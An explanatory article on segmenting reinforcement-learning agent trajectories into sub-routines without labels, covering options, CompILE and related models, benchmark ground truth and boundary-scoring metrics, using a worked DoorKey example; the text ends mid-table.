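# Segmenting an agent's trajectories into sub-routines without labels, and what this explains about learned behaviour

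## Trajectories, sub-routines and what a segmentation could explain

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. Researchers can record everything the agent observes and does at each step, but the record is one unbroken list. A person watching the same episode sees separate parts, such as fetching a key, opening a door and walking to the exit. Trajectory segmentation is the attempt to recover such parts automatically, in most of the work covered here without anyone marking where they begin and end. Researchers first wanted the parts to make agents learn faster. Some now hope to use them to explain behaviour that an agent has already learned, which is harder because a tidy description of a record need not describe the process that produced it.

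### An episode in twelve steps

At each time step the agent perceives the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) define in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* as a mapping from states to the probabilities of taking each available action, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$. In current agents the policy is generally a trained neural network. Where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, an observation replaces the full state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, $((s_1,a_1),(s_2,a_2),\dots,(s_T,a_T))$.

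DoorKey is a task in Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds for testing agents. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and reach a green goal square. According to the Farama Foundation, the usable actions are turning left, turning right, moving forward, picking up an object and toggling an object such as a door, and the task is hard for classical methods because rewards are scarce. The running example is an invented episode in a similar world. The key lies on one side of the first room and the locked door is in the opposite wall, with the goal straight behind it.

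| Steps | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | forward, forward, right, pickup | The agent walks up to the key and takes it at step 4 |
| 5–9 | left, forward, forward, left, toggle | The agent walks to the door and opens it at step 9 |
| 10–12 | forward, forward, forward | The agent passes through the door and reaches the goal at step 12 |

Each row of the table shows a segment, a contiguous run of time steps. The boundaries fall at steps 4 and 9, where a boundary is numbered by the last step of the segment before it. Each segment is an instance of a sub-routine, a stretch of behaviour that achieves one part of a task and could recur in other tasks. For example, "fetch the key" would be just as useful in a world where the key opens a chest. *Unsupervised Learning of Temporal Abstractions with Slot-based Transformers* (Gopalakrishnan, Irie and colleagues, 2022) gives the example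 of a trip from London to New York, with sub-routines such as buying the ticket, getting to the airport and boarding. These are mostly self-contained, so they carry over to journeys between other cities.

### Options

Sutton and colleagues gave the idea its standard formal version, the option. An option has three components:

- an initiation set $\mathcal{I}$, the states in which the agent may start it;
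- a policy $\pi$, which selects actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition $\beta$, which assigns to each state the probability that the option stops there.

Their example is an option for opening a door. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it. Its termination condition is met when the door is open, and its initiation set excludes states with no door. After starting the option, the agent draws an action from the policy $\pi$, arrives in a new state $s'$, stops with probability $\beta(s')$ and otherwise draws again. When the option stops, a higher-level policy selects the next one. A single action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so the same mathematics applies to behaviour as short as a muscle twitch or as long as a journey to a distant city.

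A trajectory does not label the parts of an option. If the agent in the running example used a door-opening option, the record contains five actions from the option's policy, one state where the option started, four where it continued and one where it stopped, but does not mark them as such. Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery*, therefore treat options as latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that a model has to infer. They also assume that an option can start in any state, a common simplification that removes one of the three unknowns.

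The agent also doesn't need to have had any options. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, that single actions are always enough to express an optimal policy. A "flat" agent, one network with no built-in parts, could produce the twelve steps of the table exactly. If an agent does run options, its next action depends on the option under way as well as the current state, so it can act differently in the same square because a different option is under way.

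### Why researchers wanted parts

The original motive for sub-routines was efficiency. Sutton and colleagues describe a traveller who first decides whether to make a trip, then whether to fly or drive, then how to call a taxi, down to dialling each digit, and nobody plans the whole trip at that last level. The running example gives a crude idea of how much this shortens the search. Five usable actions over twelve steps allow $5^{12}$ action sequences, about 244 million, while three options over three decisions allow 27.

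Klissarov and colleagues group the benefits by the problem each one eases. Exploration improves because the agent commits to a coherent course of action instead of choosing afresh at every step. Credit assignment, working out which earlier decision led to a late reward, is easier when there are only a few large decisions to consider. Planning takes less computation because a model of an option predicts where the option will end and how much reward it will collect on the way. The planner can then jump from one decision point to the next, making fewer predictions in which errors could accumulate. Sub-routines can also be reused. Kipf, Li and colleagues (2019), in *CompILE*, compare this to a cook who slices and chops in many different recipes. Klissarov and colleagues instead compare it to a software library, whose functions a programmer can call without needing to know how they work inside.

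Reusing skills also has drawbacks. A ready-made door-opening skill fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, and an agent restricted to its skills may never find the best behaviour. Discovering the skills can take more data and computing than solving the task directly, so it is worthwhile mainly when the agent will face many related tasks or can use existing data.

These motives all concern how a part helps a learner. An option can speed up learning without matching anything people have a word for, and Klissarov and colleagues caution that only some hierarchical methods produce behaviour that people can interpret. They see an opportunity for oversight in the methods that do. An observer can understand little from the forces at a robot's joints, but can follow and correct a sequence such as "reach the stairs" followed by "descend to the first floor".

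### From skills to explanations

Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use segmentation to explain an agent's decisions. Some earlier methods explain a decision by identifying whole trajectories in the training data that influenced it. But one trajectory often mixes several behaviours. If episode 212 contains a search, a retreat and a dash for the goal, learning that the agent turned left because of that episode does not show which behaviour mattered. Rishav and colleagues first cut the trajectories into behaviours and then trace each action to one of them.

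Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, insist on separating the explanation target, which is what someone wants explained, from the explanation source, which is the information used to explain it. In the method of Rishav and colleagues, the target is a single action and the source is a discovered behaviour. On this reading, the method answers the question "what behavior is this action part of?" For step 7 of the running example, the answer would be that the agent moved forward as part of going to open the door. This places the step in a pattern, but leaves open why the agent has the pattern and what in its network produces it.

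Rachum and colleagues also hold that a behaviour is more than a stretch of one episode. It recurs across episodes, a policy can show it to a greater or lesser degree, and it concerns only some states or some kinds of action. Their example is a music recommender that plays the same pop song for a tenth of all requests. No single play looks unusual, so only the pattern needs explaining. They define a behaviour measure as any function $m$ that assigns a number to a policy, with larger numbers meaning the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For the grid world, one such measure would be the probability of choosing pickup, averaged over a fixed set of observations in which a key lies directly ahead. This number depends only on the policy and can be computed without running a new episode, whereas a segment always comes from a particular run. Steps 1 to 4 are at most one instance of a tendency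 to fetch keys, so an explanation of that tendency built from segments has to find the same part in many trajectories.

### Cloning and autoencoding

The segmentation models build on two training techniques. One is behavioural cloning, which means training a model to reproduce recorded actions. Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2018), in *TACO*, write the objective as choosing the parameters $\theta$ of a policy so as to maximise, on average over the recorded trajectories,

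$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

At step 4 of the example, the model observes the key straight ahead and assigns a probability to every action. If it gives pickup a probability of 0.5, the loss for that step is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69; at 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the total loss. It does not use rewards, and it does not need the rules of the environment, because the probability of moving from one state to the next does not depend on $\theta$.

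When a cloned agent acts, small errors carry it into states that the demonstrations never covered, where its predictions are worse, so it drifts further. This drift does not occur when the model is used only to segment existing trajectories, because it makes its predictions on the recorded states. However, a good clone matches the original policy's choices on those states but may not arrive at them in the same way.

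The other technique is autoencoding. An encoder network compresses the input into a small code, a decoder network reconstructs the input from that code, and training penalises the difference between the input and the reconstruction. Because the code is small, the encoder learns to keep only what helps most with the reconstruction.

Kipf and colleagues put the two together. Their encoder divides the trajectory into segments and summarises segment $i$ in a latent code $z_i$, and the decoder is a cloned policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, z_i)$ that reproduces the segment's actions given the states and the code. For one fixed choice of cuts and codes, the cloning objective becomes

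$$\sum_{i}\ \sum_{t \in \text{segment } i} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, z_i).$$

Each segment has a single code, so a cut is worthwhile where a new code predicts the following actions better than the old one. In the example, a code that stands for "head for the key" may predict steps 1 to 4 well and step 5 badly, which is a reason to cut after step 4. But the decoder also receives the state. When a closed door fills the square ahead, the observation alone may be enough to predict a toggle, in which case the code doesn't improve the prediction. Whether the cuts that improve prediction are also the meaningful ones depends on which actions can be predicted from the state alone.

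The main systems vary this scheme. CompILE finds segments one after another, OMPN infers them from a layered memory, and SloTTAr uses a fixed set of vectors, called slots, that compete for the time steps.

### Degrees of supervision

Researchers use the word "unsupervised" for models that receive very different amounts of help. With the most help, a person marks every boundary and names every segment. Training is then simple, because each sub-policy can be cloned from the segments that share its name. The parts are interpretable because people defined them. Shiarlis and colleagues object that somebody has to go through each demonstration by hand.

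A sketch takes less labelling work because it lists the names of the sub-routines in order but omits their timing. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) introduced policy sketches for a crafting game. The sketches for making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood", so the learner can tell that the tasks share this component, but not what wood is or how to get it. Each name has its own sub-policy, which acts until it selects a special STOP action, and then the sub-policy for the next name takes over. Andreas and colleagues trained these sub-policies by trial and error on reward. TACO uses sketches with recorded demonstrations, and the model must align a short list of names with a long list of steps while it learns to imitate them. For the running example, the sketch would be "key, door, goal". The two boundaries between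 these names can fall in any two of the eleven gaps between the twelve steps, which gives 55 possible alignments.

A model given only the number of segments still has the same 55 ways to cut the trajectory, but the segments have no names, so it must also decide whether two of them are instances of the same sub-routine. Kipf and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the correct number of segments is weak supervision. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note that CompILE and OMPN both take this number as known, during training or when segmenting new data. Their own model, SloTTAr, needs only a histogram of how many sub-routines the training trajectories contain, but they still decline to call it fully unsupervised.

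If the model receives no information, any of the eleven gaps could hold a boundary, so the number of candidates rises from 55 to $2^{11}$, or 2,048. "The number of parts" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the number of segments or the number of kinds of sub-routine. An episode with two keys and two doors might contain four segments of only two kinds, plus a walk to the goal. Most earlier methods required the number of kinds to be fixed in advance, and Villecroze and colleagues remove that requirement. In CompILE the number of segments is a separate setting, which the user must still choose even if the number of kinds is left open.

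### Matching a person's parts and matching the policy

Suppose a model cuts the example at steps 4 and 9. Its segments could match the parts a person would name without being faithful to the policy, that is, without reflecting how the policy produces its actions. They could also be faithful to the policy without matching those parts.

Suppose two agents both produce the twelve steps in the table. Agent A stores its current subgoal in its network and replaces "key" with "door" when it picks up the key. Agent B stores nothing and reacts to what it sees and holds. It takes a key when one is ahead and heads for the door once it has the key. The cuts at 4 and 9 match a person's description equally well for both agents. They also coincide with a change in the mechanism that selects A's actions, whereas B follows the same rule throughout and only the world changes.

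A third agent might follow the wall until an object blocks its path and then act on the object. Cuts that separate wall-following from acting on objects would describe this agent correctly, even though a person asked to name the parts of the task would probably not choose them. These cuts would put steps 4 and 9 in segments of their own and group the walks as one kind of behaviour.

The two questions also require different evidence. Comparing segments with a person's parts requires only the recorded trajectories and a set of reference boundaries and names. The record in the table is the same for A and B, so telling them apart requires looking inside the network or changing the situation, for instance by starting the episode with the key already in the agent's hand. B then heads for the door, whereas A, with "key" still stored as its subgoal, may look for a key it does not need.

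The source of the trajectories also matters. They may come from human demonstrators, a scripted expert or a trained agent, and segments can be faithful only to a particular policy. Rishav and colleagues segment stored data from partly trained agents, then explain the actions of another policy trained on those data. Even a perfect account of how the first agents behaved would not show that the new policy decides in the same way.

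## Deciding what counts as correct and scoring against it

To score a segmentation, researchers compare it with reference boundaries and labels, called the ground truth. Anyone can write these by hand for an invented episode of twelve steps, but a benchmark contains thousands of episodes, so its designers generate the reference boundaries with a rule. That rule largely determines what a high score means.

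### The test beds and the agents that act in them

Craft is a crafting game that Andreas and colleagues used when they introduced policy sketches. An agent walks around a grid, collects materials and works on them at places such as a workbench or a toolshed. *Learning Task Decomposition with Ordered Memory Policy Network* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced OMPN and adapted Craft to test it. Lu and colleagues recorded a scripted bot doing three tasks, making an axe, a bed and a pair of shears, each with four sub-routines. To make the axe, the bot gets wood, works at the workbench, gets iron and works at the toolshed. In one version the bot sees the whole map and follows the shortest path to the target of the current sub-routine. In the other it sees only a window around itself. Lu and colleagues also used Dial, in which a scripted, simulated robot arm presses four digits on a number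 pad.

Kipf and colleagues built two test environments for CompILE. One is a ten-by-ten grid world, where the agent follows a list of three to five instructions such as "visit tree" or "pick up heart", and a shortest-path search produces its moves. The other is a reacher, a two-jointed arm that moves in a plane and must touch coloured spheres with its tip in a given order. A hand-coded controller opens or closes the elbow until the tip is at the right distance from the shoulder, and turns the shoulder towards the target.

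Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested SloTTAr on Craft and on four Minigrid tasks. The running example is based on one of these, DoorKey. UnlockPickup ends with the agent picking up a box instead of walking to a goal, BlockedUnlockPickup adds an obstacle that the agent must clear away, and in KeyCorridor the agent needs a key and must open doors to reach a ball. The Minigrid trajectories come from a neural network trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, until its return per episode reached at least 0.9, which is close to optimal. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues recorded 10,000 episodes for training and another 1,000 each for validation and testing.

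| Test bed | Who acts | Where a reference segment ends |
|---|---|---|
| Craft | Scripted bot | At each USE action |
| Minigrid | Network trained with A2C | At each PICKUP or TOGGLE action |
| CompILE's grid world | Shortest-path planner | Where the agent picks up or reaches the object on its list |
| Reacher | Hand-coded controller | Where the arm touches the current target |

Only the Minigrid trajectories in this table come from an agent that learned its behaviour. Shiarlis and colleagues recorded a trained agent in Craft, but they gave their model, TACO, the sketches. Lu and colleagues say that Shiarlis's team did not release those recordings, so the Craft scores in the two papers are for different trajectories.

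How much a segmentation explains depends on which agent produced the trajectories. The Craft bot works through a list of sub-routines and computes a path to each target in turn. Like agent A in the previous section, it switches targets at the reference boundaries, so a segmentation that finds them also describes how the bot decides. The A2C network has no such list, and we can't tell from a high score on Minigrid whether anything in the network changes at the cuts.

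### Boundaries that an action gives away

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues take their reference boundaries from delimiter actions. In Craft, a sub-routine ends wherever the bot performs USE, and in Minigrid, wherever the agent performs PICKUP or TOGGLE. The running example has a pickup at step 4 and a toggle at step 9, so the rule puts boundaries at those steps. The walk to the goal has no delimiter and ends with the episode.

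A program that cuts after every delimiter action would get a perfect score on these benchmarks without learning anything, because the same rule produced the reference boundaries. SloTTAr comes close, with a boundary F1 of 99.8 out of 100 on the full-map version of Craft. SloTTAr and CompILE both receive the actions as input, and OMPN learns to predict them, so a high score shows that the model has rediscovered a marker already in its data. Such a score is weak evidence that the model would find the parts of a task when no particular action marks where each one ends.

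Still, the models get no label for the marker action, and the training objective rewards them only for predicting actions. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suspected that OMPN did badly on Minigrid because there are two delimiters instead of one, so they replaced every PICKUP with TOGGLE and trained it again. Its F1 rose from 45.0 to 46.3 on DoorKey and from 55.3 to 62.4 on UnlockPickup, but both gains are small next to the standard deviation between training runs, which was 14 and 18 points respectively in the rewritten data. So OMPN can miss a marker that is present in the data. The experiment does not test whether a successful model depends on the marker. Testing that would require hiding the delimiter actions from the model, or using a task in which the same action also occurs in the middle of a sub-routine.

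CompILE's test environments contain similar cues. In the "pick up" task, the planner replaces the last move towards an object with a pickup action, so every segment ends with one. The reacher task has no special action, but the observation includes a visibility value for each sphere, which drops from 1 to 0 when the arm touches that sphere in its turn. A program that cuts at each drop would find every boundary between targets, though its cuts might all be off by the same single step. CompILE itself gets an F1 of 74.3 on episodes with three targets when only exact boundary matches count.

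The delimiter rule also depends only on the action, not on its result. If an agent toggled an empty square by mistake, the rule would still end a sub-routine there. A near-optimal agent rarely does this, but the rule would work much less well for a clumsy or half-trained agent, and those are often the agents whose behaviour needs explaining.

### Where the correct boundary is uncertain

The "visit" task in CompILE's grid world has no delimiter action. The agent completes "visit tree" by moving onto any tree, and it may also cross an object on its way to something else. Suppose its instructions are to visit a tree, a rock and a flower, in that order, and a heart lies on the shortest path to the tree. The agent's moves up to the tree would have been the same if the instructions had begun with the heart, so we can't tell from those moves whether there is a boundary at the heart. Kipf and colleagues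 blame this ambiguity for some of the lower rewards their model earned when it carried out "visit" instructions itself, since its rule for ending a sub-routine could respond to an object that the agent had crossed by accident.

Even when a boundary has a clear marker, the cut can go before or after it. Lu and colleagues noticed that CompILE's cuts in Craft seemed consistently one step off. A segment that starts with the USE action may be just as sensible as one that ends with it. The researchers concede that the ground truth "can be ad hoc" and call for better benchmarks and metrics.

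Psychologists obtain reference boundaries differently, by asking people to watch a film and press a key whenever one meaningful unit of activity ends and another begins. Turning the key presses into a single list takes several decisions. In *The Hippocampal Film Editor*, sixteen observers watched each film. The researchers subtracted 0.9 seconds from each key press to allow for reaction time, merged presses within about two seconds of one another, and counted how many observers had marked each boundary.

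People agree on boundaries far more than chance would produce, but not completely. In *Aging alters neural activity at event boundaries in the hippocampus*, young adults marked 82% of the twelve film boundaries that an earlier group had agreed on most, and older adults marked 86%, though each group had only fourteen people. Agreement on ordinary boundaries is presumably lower. *Dynamic data visualizations as events* reports mean agreement scores of 0.64 and 0.61 for two groups who watched animated maps. These viewers pressed a key about eleven times per map on average, but the standard deviation was nearly ten, so they differed greatly in how finely they divided what they saw.

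Boundaries also vary in strength. In *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts*, one group of people marked boundaries in a film and another group rated how strong those boundaries felt. Boundaries that more people marked were rated stronger. The paper also cites earlier work in which viewers who divided a film coarsely placed boundaries that lined up with those of viewers who divided it finely.

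These findings suggest that a yes-or-no list of boundaries is too crude. In the running example, one viewer might describe steps 1 to 9 as a single part, "get through the locked door", and another might separate walking to the key from taking it. A model that predicts only the boundary at 9 has found a coarser version of the same structure, yet its recall is 50%. A graded reference would weight each boundary by the share of people who marked it. Human agreement also suggests how high a score could reasonably go. In *The semantic structure of events consistently influences episodic memory recall over time*, two researchers divided the same videos independently and compared their boundaries by precision, recall and F1, the measures that the segmentation models use. If two careful people reach an F1 of 80 with each other, we have little reason to expect a model to score higher against either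 of them.

### Boundary F1

Precision is the share of predicted boundaries that are correct, and recall is the share of reference boundaries that the model found:

$$P = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{predicted boundaries}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{reference boundaries}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The papers multiply the result by 100. A prediction matches if it is within a chosen tolerance of a reference boundary. Kipf and colleagues report the reacher results with tolerances of 0 and 1, because the arm moves smoothly and the exact step of a transition is hard to identify. Lu and colleagues use a tolerance of 1, as do Gopalakrishnan and colleagues.

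Suppose a model cuts the running example at 5 and 7, when the reference boundaries are 4 and 9. Neither cut is exactly right, so at tolerance 0 the F1 is 0. At tolerance 1, the cut at 5 matches the boundary at 4, but the cut at 7 is unmatched because it is two steps from 9. Precision and recall are both 50%, so the F1 is 50.

A program that ignores the episode and cuts every three steps would place cuts at 3, 6 and 9. At tolerance 1, the cuts at 3 and 9 match and the one at 6 does not, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and the F1 is 80. The program scores well because the tolerance is large compared with the segments. Three positions match each reference boundary, so six of the eleven possible positions count as correct. In an episode of 200 steps with the same two boundaries, only six of 199 positions would count, and a cut made without looking at the episode would rarely match.

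Papers also differ in how they count matches. Suppose a model puts both of its cuts near the key, at 3 and 4, and misses the door. If each reference boundary can be matched only once, the F1 at tolerance 1 is 50. Kipf and colleagues count how many predictions have a matching reference boundary and how many reference boundaries have a matching prediction. Both predictions then have a match, so precision is 1, recall is one half and the F1 is 67. The formula that Lu and colleagues print adds up the matches over all pairs of predictions and reference boundaries. The boundary at 4 matches both cuts, which counts as two matches, so precision and recall are both 1 and the F1 is 100, although the model missed the door. With an extra cut at 9, recall would be 1.5. Matching each boundary at most once avoids these results, and the figures below use that method.

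Papers also differ on whether the last step of an episode counts as a boundary. Every episode ends, so a model credited with finding the end gets one boundary right without having to detect it. Lu and colleagues count as many boundaries as there are sub-routines, which includes the end of the last one, and for Dial their procedure adds the final step to the predictions automatically. Kipf and colleagues appear to leave it out. Their simplest baseline places 24.8% of the interior boundaries exactly right on reacher episodes with three targets. Counting the final step as a correct third boundary would raise its F1 at tolerance 0 to at least 50, but they report 39.0.

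In the running example, counting the final step, 12, as a boundary raises the F1 of the cuts at 5 and 7 from 50 to 67 at tolerance 1, and from 0 to 33 at tolerance 0. The increase is larger when an episode has fewer segments, so F1 scores that count the final step can't be compared with scores that don't, even on the same data.

### Alignment accuracy

Alignment accuracy compares every time step instead of only the boundaries. Each step $t$ has a reference index $s_t$ and a predicted index $\hat{s}_t$, and the score is the share of steps on which they agree:

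$$\text{alignment accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[\hat{s}_t = s_t].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues number the reference sub-routines from left to right, so a step's index shows only whether it belongs to the first segment, the second, and so on.

With cuts at 5 and 7, the predicted segments are steps 1–5, 6–7 and 8–12. They agree with the reference on steps 1–4, 6–7 and 10–12, which is 9 steps out of 12, or 75%. The blind cuts at 3, 6 and 9 produce four segments where the reference has three. Steps 1–3 and 5–6 agree, but from step 7 on each segment's number is one higher than the reference's, so the accuracy is 5/12, or 42%. The blind cuts therefore have a lower alignment accuracy than the cuts at 5 and 7, despite a much higher F1. The two scores also diverge on real data. In KeyCorridor,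 CompILE has an F1 of 0 and an alignment accuracy of 45.

A single extra cut early in the episode can lower the accuracy drastically. Adding a cut at 2 to the correct cuts at 4 and 9 gives every step from 3 onwards the wrong segment number, so only two of the twelve steps agree with the reference. Kipf and colleagues use another score that depends on order, which compares each predicted boundary with the reference boundary in the same position. On reacher episodes with five targets, CompILE scores 41.7 on this measure and 69.3 on F1 at tolerance 0, which does not depend on order.

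To judge any of these numbers, we need to know how well guessing would score. The running example has only 55 possible pairs of cuts, so we can score them all.

| Predicted boundaries | F1, tolerance 0 | F1, tolerance 1 | F1, tolerance 1, counting step 12 | Alignment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9 (reference) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5, 7 | 0 | 50 | 67 | 75 |
| 3, 6, 9 | 40 | 80 | 86 | 42 |
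| 2, 4, 9 | 80 | 80 | 86 | 17 |
| Average of all 55 pairs of cuts | 18 | 49 | 66 | 67 |

On an episode this short, random guessing also reaches an F1 of 50 at tolerance 1, and an alignment accuracy of 75% is only eight points above chance. The benchmarks have longer episodes, so their chance levels will differ, but the calculation is easy to repeat for any dataset. *Dynamic data visualizations as events* shuffled the timing of each human viewer's key presses 10,000 times, keeping their number fixed, and compared the real agreement between viewers with the agreement among the shuffled presses. The same procedure would work for a segmentation model. A second baseline should cut after the delimiter actions, to show how much of the score a single visible marker can account for.

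### Measures from text and speech

Researchers who divide documents into topics have the same problem with near misses, and one of their solutions is a measure called $P_k$. It takes every pair of points $k$ steps apart in the sequence and compares whether the reference and the prediction put them in the same segment. $P_k$ is the share of pairs on which the two disagree, so lower is better. $k$ is usually half the average length of a reference segment, which gives $k = 2$ in the running example.

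The pair can take ten positions, from steps 1 and 3 to steps 10 and 12. The cuts at 5 and 7 give the wrong answer at six of them, so $P_k$ is 0.6. The blind cuts at 3, 6 and 9 give 0.4. A program that makes no cuts also gets 0.4, since it is wrong only at the four positions where the pair straddles a real boundary. By this measure the blind cuts are no better than making no cuts, and the cuts at 5 and 7 are worse. The cuts at 2, 4 and 9, which have the lowest alignment accuracy, get 0.2, because $P_k$ does not depend on how the segments are numbered.

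$P_k$ has a weakness of its own. If two cuts fall between the pair of points, the points lie in different segments, exactly as they would with one cut, so $P_k$ can overlook a superfluous boundary close to a real one. WindowDiff corrects this by comparing the number of boundaries between the points:

$$\text{WindowDiff} = \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{i=1}^{T-k} \mathbb{1}\big[\,b_{\text{ref}}(i,i+k) \neq b_{\text{pred}}(i,i+k)\,\big],$$

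where $b(i,i+k)$ is the number of boundaries between steps $i$ and $i+k$. For cuts at 3, 4 and 9, the superfluous cut at 3 costs one position in ten under $P_k$ and two in ten under WindowDiff.

In speech research, where the task is to find the point at which one sound gives way to the next, the R-value deals with models that raise their recall by cutting too often. It uses the recall $H$ in percent and the percentage of excess boundaries, $O = 100\,(\text{predicted}/\text{reference} - 1)$:

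$$r_1 = \sqrt{(100-H)^2 + O^2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{H - 100 - O}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{|r_1| + |r_2|}{200}.$$

The term $r_1$ is the distance from the ideal, where recall is complete and the number of cuts is right. $r_2$ is zero when every predicted cut is correct and grows with the number of incorrect cuts. At tolerance 1, the cuts at 5 and 7 have $H = 50$ and $O = 0$, and the blind cuts have $H = 100$ and $O = 50$. Both get an R-value of 0.57, so the blind cuts lose the 30-point lead they had on F1. A program that cuts after every step gets −2.8.

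Someone who wants to know exactly where a behaviour ends needs F1 at a small tolerance, but WindowDiff is better for assessing the rough division of an episode. Either score means little without the chance level for comparison.

### Whether the same sub-routine gets the same label

All the scores so far compare one trajectory with its own reference, so none of them tests whether a model gives the same sub-routine the same label in different episodes. Boundary F1 doesn't use labels, and the labels in alignment accuracy are only positions in the sequence.

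Two tasks in Craft show the difference. Making an axe takes four steps: get wood, work at the workbench, get iron, and work at the toolshed. Making a bed also takes four: get wood, work at the toolshed, get grass, and work at the workbench. Work at the workbench therefore has index 2 in the first task and index 4 in the second. A model whose latent codes count the segments from 1 to 4 would get a perfect alignment score even though it gives the two visits to the workbench different codes.

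One remedy, used in research on dividing videos into actions, is optimal label matching. The evaluator counts how many time steps each code shares with each true kind of sub-routine, then pairs codes with kinds, one to one, so that as many steps as possible agree. The Hungarian method, an algorithm for assignment problems, finds the best pairing efficiently. For example, one axe episode and one bed episode might have eight segments between them, all equally long. If the codes only number the segments in order, code 1 always means "get wood", but codes 2, 3 and 4 each cover two different kinds, and a pairing can get only one of the two right. The best possible score is then five segments out of eight, or 63%. Codes that follow the kind of sub-routine would score 100%.

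The evaluator has to choose one pairing for the whole dataset, because with a new pairing for every episode the counting codes would again score perfectly. The pairing must also be one-to-one. If several codes could share a kind, a model that gave every segment its own code would get full marks. But this condition also lowers the score of a model that separates "fetch the key from the left" from "fetch the key from the right", which may be a real distinction in how the agent behaves.

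Normalised mutual information avoids explicit pairing. It measures how much knowing the code $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the kind of sub-routine $Y$. One common version is

$$\text{NMI}(Z,Y) = \frac{I(Z;Y)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(H(Z)+H(Y))},$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable, and $I$ is the reduction. A value of 1 means that codes and kinds correspond exactly. The counting codes get 0.71 on the two Craft episodes, since position does carry some information about the kind of work. A sensible baseline for this measure is therefore the score of codes that record only position, and not zero.

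*Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (2022) reports NMI alongside F1 and alignment accuracy for OCN, a model in which a controller selects among several learned options. NMI reached 1 in four of five training runs. The training sequences included AC and CD, where each letter stands for a subtask. Because C comes second in one and first in the other, codes based only on position could not have scored 1. The evaluation also recorded how often each option completed each subtask on its own, which tests whether the option can do what its label suggests.

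In the "pick up" task in CompILE's grid world, the model finds the boundaries reliably but labels the segments in an unexpected way. The instructions name types of object, but when Kipf and colleagues ran each of the model's sub-policies in 1,000 random environments and recorded where it stopped, they found that the codes stood mostly for places in the grid and depended only slightly on the type of object there. The training objective only requires codes that predict the agent's path, and codes for places do that well enough.

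## Finding segments one after another with CompILE

CompILE (Compositional Imitation Learning and Execution) makes one pass over a trajectory for each segment. On each pass, a recurrent network, which reads the steps in order and keeps a running summary, predicts where the current segment ends. The model encodes that segment as a latent code, masks the segment out and repeats this on the rest. Training moves the boundaries to where they help the decoder policy reconstruct the recorded actions from the codes and states.

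### The generative model

Villecroze and colleagues restate CompILE's assumptions as a procedure for generating a trajectory. The agent picks one of $K$ equally likely sub-routines and draws a number of steps from a Poisson distribution, a distribution over whole numbers with a chosen average. It follows the sub-routine's policy for that many steps, then picks again. This procedure fixes a segment's length at its start, whereas an option stops because of the state it has reached. An agent that worked this way might walk past the key because it had steps left. The planners and controllers in CompILE's test environments switch when they reach a target, so the procedure does not describe how those agents decide, though it makes the model easier to fit.

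Kipf and colleagues write $b_i$ for the first step of the next segment, with $b_0 = 1$ and $b_M = T+1$ for $M$ segments. The boundaries at 4 and 9 in the running example therefore become $b_1 = 5$ and $b_2 = 10$. The probability of the recorded actions, given the states, is

$$p_\theta(a_{1:T}\mid s_{1:T}) = \sum_{b_{1:M}}\sum_{z_{1:M}}\prod_{i=1}^{M}\left[\prod_{t=b_{i-1}}^{b_i-1}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,z_i)\right]p(b_i\mid b_{i-1})\,p(z_i).$$

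The bracket contains the probability that the decoder assigns to one segment's actions, given that segment's code. The other two factors are priors, the probabilities that the model assigns to a segment length and a code before it processes any data. The sums run over every way of cutting the trajectory and choosing the codes. With ten codes and three non-empty segments, the running example has 55 × 1,000 = 55,000 combinations. Training episodes in the grid world can last 42 steps, which raises the number to 820,000.

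Instead of adding up all these terms, CompILE trains a second network, the recognition model $q_\phi$, to infer likely boundaries and codes from the recorded trajectory. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(b,z\mid a,s)}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid s,b,z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(b,z\mid a,s)\,\|\,p(b,z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the actions. The second penalises inferred distributions that differ from the priors, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of this penalty.

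### Soft segment masks

The recognition model reads the state and action at each step, then scores every time step as a possible boundary and scores the $K$ codes. CompILE adds random noise to the boundary scores and converts them into weights that sum to 1 over all positions. A temperature setting controls how much of the weight is on a single position. CompILE uses these weights because a hard choice of boundary would be difficult to train, since moving a cut from step 3 to step 4 is a jump with no gradient.

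A step belongs to segment $i$ if boundary $i$ has not yet come and all earlier boundaries have. Kipf and colleagues express this as

$$P(t \in C_i) = P(t < b_i)\prod_{j=0}^{i-1}P(t \ge b_j), \qquad P(t \ge b_j) = \sum_{k \le t} q_\phi(b_j = k),$$

where $C_i$ is the set of steps in segment $i$. Take a trajectory of four steps and two segments, in which the model puts the first boundary at step 3 with probability 0.8 and at step 4 with probability 0.2.

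| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
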